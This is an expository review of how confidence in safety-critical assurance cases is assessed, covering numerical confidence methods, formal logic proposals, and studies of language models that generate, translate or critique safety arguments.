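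- Systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents and incidents. This would take a long historical record, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

### Are these only corner cases?

A defender could answer that every method fails somewhere and that these techniques may still work well on ordinary arguments. Graydon and Holloway accepted that this was plausible. One counterexample shows that a technique can fail but not how often it does. The defender would need studies of typical analysts assessing typical arguments, rather than one worked example, to show that it usually works.

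Some of the cases are extreme. Few analysts would calculate anything after deciding that their hazard list was 99.9% likely to be incomplete. The faulty proof is more realistic, because one bad item among many good ones is ordinary in a large project, and finding it is a main purpose of reviewing a safety case.

They also worried that readers would trust a number more than a verbal judgment based on the same evidence. Bloomfield and John Rushby, who defend a limited use of numbers, recall cases in which each misled people. Planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, with disastrous results. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk figures that understated the danger, while engineers had serious concerns that they had not put into numbers.

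### The reply from Bloomfield and Rushby

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's general approach to building and judging assurance cases. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they presented a new method of calculating confidence and stated that the counterexamples do not affect it. They repeated this in the abstract of their March 2026 revision (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026).

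Part of their mathematics comes from the Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability that several claims are all true. That probability cannot exceed the probability of the least probable claim, because the claims cannot all be true if that one is false. It also cannot be lower than 1 minus the sum of the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability. If the doubts sum to more than 1, the lower bound is zero. Neither bound requires the claims to be independent.

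If 20 claims each have a 99% probability of being true and one has a 5% probability, the average is 94.5%, but the probability that all 21 are true is at most 5%, however strong the other 20 are. If the weak claim rises to 99%, the doubts add up to 21%, so the probability that all 21 are true is between 79% and 99%. Anyone who used these bounds for the main claim would notice the weak claim immediately.

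However, the lower bound falls with every claim added, so with 21 claims at about 80% each it is zero even when nothing is wrong. Barrett and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, with a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim depended on three steps, and they put their confidence at 48% for detecting an attack, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for removing the system. The doubts add up to 115%, so the lower bound is zero. Multiplying the three figures gives about 22%, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider correct here, because each figure already assumes that the previous step succeeded.

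For this reason they no longer recommend the lower bound for general use. For a list of hazards, their new method takes a weighted average, much like the techniques that Graydon and Holloway criticized, and they concede that it is not particularly sensitive to one weak claim among many. To guard against masking, they have reviewers first look for defeaters and decide that every claim is true and every step of reasoning sound. Reviewers would reject a claim with 5% support at this stage, and the engineers would have to fix it before anyone calculated confidence.

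This is a fair answer to the faulty proof and the bad operating record, as long as the reviewers notice them. The protection then depends on the reviewers, not the arithmetic. If they accepted one claim with only 60% confidence and 20 others with 95%, the average would still be 93%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that giving each claim its own number makes the weak one easier to spot, which is reasonable if people look at the individual numbers as well as the overall figure.

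Their answer on the hazard list is stronger. They treat the completeness of the list as a condition on the whole step, so they multiply confidence in the other claims by confidence that the list is complete. If confidence in the other claims is 90%, the result is 89.9% when the list is almost certainly complete and about 0.1% when it almost certainly is not.

They are less convincing on how to divide up hazards. With two claims at 95% and 50%, a plain average gives 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten claims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, because arguments usually divide in natural places and confidence in each smaller piece would change. That is true of a test campaign cut into ten parts, but ten separate hazards can each have a complete proof. A better answer is to use their own weights. If each hazard's weight reflects its share of the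 risk, the ten new claims divide the old claim's weight between them and the total stays at 72.5%. Analysts then need trustworthy weights, which Graydon and Holloway had said were hard to obtain.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not separately answer the examples about incompetent engineers or about frequency and severity. They also report no trial with users, although their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), had mentioned plans to evaluate the approach in industry, following Graydon's ideas among others. The reply therefore answers the main counterexamples by argument, and the three tests from 2016 have yet to be done for the new method. The method's inventors also do not ask people to rely on the final figure alone. As Barrett and colleagues noted, the inventors had said that the absolute values for higher-level claims mean little and that people should use them only for comparison.

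### What practitioners use

In recent interviews, 19 practitioners said they most often gained confidence through peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. They preferred qualitative methods, and some doubted that a calculation would give trustworthy results. The extra work was another barrier to using calculations. Graydon and Holloway raised the same concern in 2016, when they found that one technique required at least 51 diagram elements for each item of evidence.

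Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated how long such methods take to apply. For an argument with about 350 elements, they predicted 13 hours with their own method, Certus, 14 with a Bayesian method and 26 with a Dempster–Shafer method. That would be little time for an aircraft project. But they assumed that software would fill in most of the settings, and they relied on intuition to allow five minutes for each judgment about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how to combine claims. The evidence judgments account for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. The Dempster–Shafer method takes longer mainly because it needs two judgments per item, each assumed to take five minutes. Diemert and Weber describe the results as rough illustrations and say that accurate times would require a study with real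 users.

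## Surveys of the evidence for formal logic and language models in safety arguments

Since at least 1992, researchers have suggested writing safety arguments in formal logic so that software can check the reasoning. More recently, others have suggested using LLMs to write arguments or look for flaws in them. Graydon surveyed the formal-logic proposals in 2015 and, with Lehman, the LLM proposals in 2025. Neither survey found good evidence that the methods improve safety arguments.

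### Arguments in symbols

An engineer might claim that an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, are disabled whenever it is not on the ground. The engineer could write this as ¬on_ground ⇒ ¬reversers_enabled, where ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". A proof checker can then test whether a conclusion follows from this claim and others like it.

Graydon pointed out that "formal" can mean three things. A notation may have strict rules about which boxes can connect, while the text in the boxes stays in English. The claims themselves may be written in symbols. Or the argument may be deductive, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Safety arguments are seldom deductive. Engineers typically argue that they searched adequately for hazards and dealt with every hazard they found, so all the hazards are under control. But they may have missed one. If they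 change the first premise to "we have found every hazard", the argument becomes deductive, but the same doubt now applies to that premise.

To find proposals, Graydon searched four digital libraries for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". When a search returned many results (one returned 40,283), Graydon read only the first 60. Graydon selected 72 papers by title and abstract, then narrowed these to 20 using the full texts. Graydon made the selection alone, so another researcher might have chosen a slightly different set. Eleven of the 20 papers proposed expressing some or all of an argument's content in symbolic, deductive logic. Six claimed or implied that automatic checking would justify more confidence, but none had substantial evidence for this. Nor did any show that the errors a checker could catch were common in practice.

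### What a proof checker can catch

A proof checker works only on the form of an argument. It can catch formal fallacies, such as assuming the conclusion or relying on contradictory premises, because these are still visible when every term is replaced with a meaningless symbol. Graydon illustrated what it misses with a short program in Prolog, a programming language for logic. From the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, Prolog derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river, though any human reader can see that "bank" has two meanings.

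The same thing can happen with brake software. Suppose an engineer enters the rule that code meets its deadlines if colleagues have reviewed it and it has passed its unit tests. The checker will apply this rule correctly, although neither premise is much evidence about timing. Or the engineer may enter a true measurement of how long a task takes when nothing interrupts it, which may or may not be good enough, depending on how the rest of the argument uses it. Graydon therefore thought that people would still have to review both the formal parts and the informal parts around them.

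The best available evidence on real errors came from Greenwell and colleagues, who had found 45 fallacies in three safety arguments. The most common were using the wrong reasons (16) and ambiguous language (10), and none of the seven kinds they found was strictly formal. But three arguments are a small sample. Two reviewers also each missed fallacies that the other flagged, so people may be missing formal fallacies too. Graydon acknowledged that nobody knew how good reviewers were at spotting them.

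John Rushby made the strongest case for formal logic in the surveyed papers. He wanted computers to check whatever they could, so that experts had more time for the rest. Reviewers could also remove an assumption and see which conclusions no longer held. Theorem provers had found subtle flaws in Rushby's own proofs, so he had some reason to expect them to find such flaws in safety arguments. He acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis and called for experiments.

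### Who can read it

A safety argument has readers long after certification, including managers who change operating procedures and engineers who modify the system. Many of them have never studied formal logic. If they misunderstand an assumption because it is in symbols, formalization could cause more safety errors than it removes. Graydon proposed five experiments to measure the benefits and costs:

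- One group reviews an argument for informal fallacies only and another for both kinds. The researchers compare the time taken and count the formal fallacies that people miss.
- Volunteers translate an argument into logic while researchers time them.
- Readers with various professional backgrounds get either a formal or a plain version, and researchers compare their speed and comprehension.
- Some people fill in an ordinary argument template and review the result, while others use a tool that checks their entries. Researchers compare the error rates.
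- Assessors judge whether evidence is good enough, with and without formalization. Researchers compare how long they take and how closely they agree.

LLMs have since made the translation easier, but they make mistakes of their own. Bloomfield (2025), in the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, reported an experiment in which Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into simple logical statements and then back into English. Of these, 101 matched the original directly and 148 had minor differences. The other 36, about 13%, had changed or lost meaning. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities".

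Translating the model back into English can also hide an error. If the model records that a threat assessment is adequate when the engineers meant only that someone had performed it, the English version will repeat the mistake, and a proof checker could not detect it either.

### Fourteen works on language models

Graydon and Lehman found 14 works that proposed using LLMs in assurance cases. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six proposed generating defeaters, and four proposed translating text into a formal language; some proposed more than one use. Much of this was early work, including four workshop papers and four preprints. Twelve of the 14 aimed to make up for human fallibility or otherwise do the job better, and six aimed to save money. Eight described a study of whether the method worked.

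These studies used the models available at the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) and GPT-4o in work by other researchers. Several generations of more capable models have since superseded both.

Four works asked a language model questions about assurance cases. One group asked 13 factual questions and set six small tasks, such as producing an example goal with two sub-goals. Graydon and Lehman objected that the answers are in manuals on the internet. They also warned against confusing a diagram with the argument it represents, since a diagram can follow every rule of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and still present a bad argument.

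Six works checked whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. In one, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 claims in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors graded each result as a complete match, a partial match or no match. The model completely identified more than half of the known defeaters.

The examples in these checks came from papers that predated the models' training cut-off, so the models may have been repeating what they had seen. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked much of what a real aircraft project has to cover. A matching test also gives no credit for a good defeater that the original authors missed. Judging quality directly is hard too. According to *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), two safety experts who reviewed LLM-generated defeaters in an earlier study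 agreed little about how good they were.

Comparative studies give the same task to several models, or try several ways of prompting one. For example, Odu and colleagues found that GPT-4o produced assurance cases closer to human-written ones than GPT-4 Turbo did (cited in Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026, *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*). Such a result helps a developer choose between two models, but both may still be unfit for the job.

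### Thinking and typing

Graydon and Lehman had a more general reason for doubt. Following a 2024 paper on ChatGPT, they argued that LLMs produce "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In the talk *LLMs Are BS*, Lehman described how models seamlessly blend true and false statements. The 2025 slides include an AI summary from a Google search about safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems. The summary was fluent, but it was partly about masks, gloves and other personal protective equipment.

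They described LLMs as "machines that BS, not machines that think" and expected the worst errors in unusual cases. Digitpatrox's *NASA finds generative AI can't be trusted* quotes an example from their March 2025 NASA memorandum, a Lotus sports car that can also travel underwater. They thought a model trained on ordinary car safety arguments would not recognize that the usual reasoning about water protection might not apply.

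This is the weakest part of their case today. The leading models of late 2026 solve hard problems that nobody had solved before, and they would very probably identify a submarine car as unusual, though they might still miss a subtler exception in a real project.

Graydon and Lehman's argument about people does not depend on how well models reason. An engineer who writes a safety argument has to work out why each step holds. Checking a fluent draft is a different task, and they said that nobody knew how well people do it. Reviewers might take shortcuts or fail to think of evidence that the draft leaves out. Working out the argument is also the expensive part, so a company saves only some typing if reviewers redo all of that thinking. If they don't, it saves more but may end up with a less safe system. Graydon and Lehman listed 14 questions about such effects, including whether people would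 still notice counterevidence and how the total cost of certification would change.

They also asked what an LLM should have to outperform besides an unaided engineer. If models help by reproducing common arguments and defeaters, a catalogue of argument patterns and a checklist of defeaters might help just as much. Researchers could plant known flaws in a safety argument, give it to three groups (one with an LLM, one with a checklist and one with neither), and compare the flaws found, the false alarms and the hours spent.

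In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) present cards that could serve as the checklist. Each card records what a defeater is, who found it and when, where it applies, why it matters and how engineers dealt with it. They released a public collection of cards so that other projects could reuse them, but left user studies for later.

### Knowing what to look for

Graydon's May 2023 talk helps to explain this emphasis on thinking. Graydon listed other accidents that had revealed dangers engineers did not know to look for. In 1988, the engines of TACA Flight 110 failed in a storm, and engineers learned that engines react differently to hail than to rain. In 2008, a British Airways Boeing 777 lost thrust on its approach to Heathrow because "sticky ice" had clogged its fuel system. Graydon did not think more testing or simulation could replace knowledge of such dangers, because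 somebody has to know which conditions to include. A simulated road, for instance, might not have a ramen shop whose logo looks like a traffic sign.

Aircraft engineers already turn such lessons into checklists. When they inspect a zone of an aircraft, they look for places where liquid could collect and for hoses without enough clearance. So the checklist in Graydon and Lehman's proposed comparison is close to existing practice.

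The talk also suggests why an LLM might help. Accident reports are public, and a model may have been trained on more of them than any engineer has read. But engineers also learn from problems they catch during design and never publish. They need judgment as well as a list of hazards, since a designer who has heard of 15-metre tsunamis may still decide that such a wave is not credible at a particular site.

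Graydon recommended first using new technology where a failure would harm few people. An autonomous crop duster that crashes in an empty field would do less harm than a self-flying taxi that crashes in Manhattan. Airlines similarly gained experience with turbine engines before flying twin-engine aircraft on long ocean routes.

Graydon and Lehman later pointed out a difficulty with applying this approach to LLMs. People usually monitor less critical systems less rigorously, so the safest places to try a new method also give the least reliable feedback. A company that wants to learn from a low-risk trial would have to monitor it more closely than usual.

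### Trials and replies

The most encouraging evidence concerns defeaters. Viger's *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025) describes a study in which eight practitioners used an LLM while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of its suggested defeaters to their cases. About 23% of the defeaters identified came only from people and about 30% only from the LLM. In a separate assessment, three reviewers judged only about 5% of 171 generated defeaters to be beyond repair.

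Viger argued that finding defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety argument, is a relatively safe use of an LLM. A false defeater makes engineers too cautious, whereas a false claim of safety could make them overconfident. That is a good reason to start with defeaters, but a long list of plausible ones takes time to check, and engineers may stop looking for others once they have it. Practitioners may also add a defeater that makes no difference to safety. The study did not compare the LLM with a checklist.

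Bloomfield had similar hopes and worries after asking ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to claims in a report on a nuclear safety project. He used the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many defeaters there were in all. If one list has n₁ items, the other n₂, and m appear on both, the estimate is n₁ × n₂ / m. His lists had about 40 items each, which gave an estimate of roughly 70. He called the exercise speculative, partly because models with similar training data will tend to find the same defeaters, which makes m too high and the estimate too low. The models missed the defeater he considered most important, although they found its general class. He found the dialogue useful and "somewhat addictive", but warned that it could displace actual thinking.

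LLMs can also review arguments. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into precise rules and had four models apply them to assurance cases from healthcare, automotive engineering and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the models did relatively well, but they sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to use. The researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. A good average score also doesn't show how often a model would miss a dangerous flaw.

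Two studies from 2026 examined arguments generated by language models, though neither used a leading model of that year. Ikhwantri and Marijan compared cases written by GPT-4o with human-written ones and concluded that the model captured content more reliably than structure. In one set, it recovered 75% of the elements in the human-written cases, but its links between elements scored only 0.50 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the 75% figure depends largely on how many elements the model writes, because their formula pairs elements without requiring any minimum similarity.

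The second is closer to industrial practice. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) worked on a wildfire-monitoring system whose makers must show that it complies with European cybersecurity law. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model run locally to keep documents confidential, search the company's files repeatedly and write 70 assurance cases. Of the 356 evidence items, 307 (86%) had references to source material, which helps with the problem of invented evidence. But Ikhwantri and colleagues made clear that this figure measures whether evidence can be traced to a source, not whether it is correct. In the brake example, a link to a real test report would count even if the tests had covered the wrong software version.

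In *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development*, Kirilenko (2025), chief product officer at the software-testing vendor Parasoft, accepted much of the criticism and agreed that a qualified person must build and sign off the final argument. Kirilenko proposed restricting LLMs to summarizing results that other tools had already verified. Kirilenko called the time savings "very real" but gave no measurements, and advised companies to check whether extra hours of oversight cancel them out.

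### Better models and human supervisors

Better models could overcome several of Graydon and Lehman's objections. They should make fewer basic mistakes, handle unusual systems better and cite real documents more reliably. To show this, researchers would need large, realistic safety cases that are not in any model's training data. Otherwise a newer model may do well only because it was trained on more of the published examples.

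Only studies of people can answer the objections about supervision. If a model makes one serious error in 1,000 claims instead of one in 20, the process may become safer, but reviewers may pay less attention and miss the errors that remain. Whether the combination is better than careful manual work depends on both the model and the reviewers, so researchers have to test them together.

Bloomfield also raised the possibility that people produce good safety cases partly because they struggle with them. British nuclear regulators treat a safety case as a way for a company to show that it understands its plant. Engineers who merely approve a correct argument might understand the system less well than those who write one. Researchers could test this by having one group write an argument and another review an LLM's version, then changing the design and asking both groups which claims no longer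 hold.
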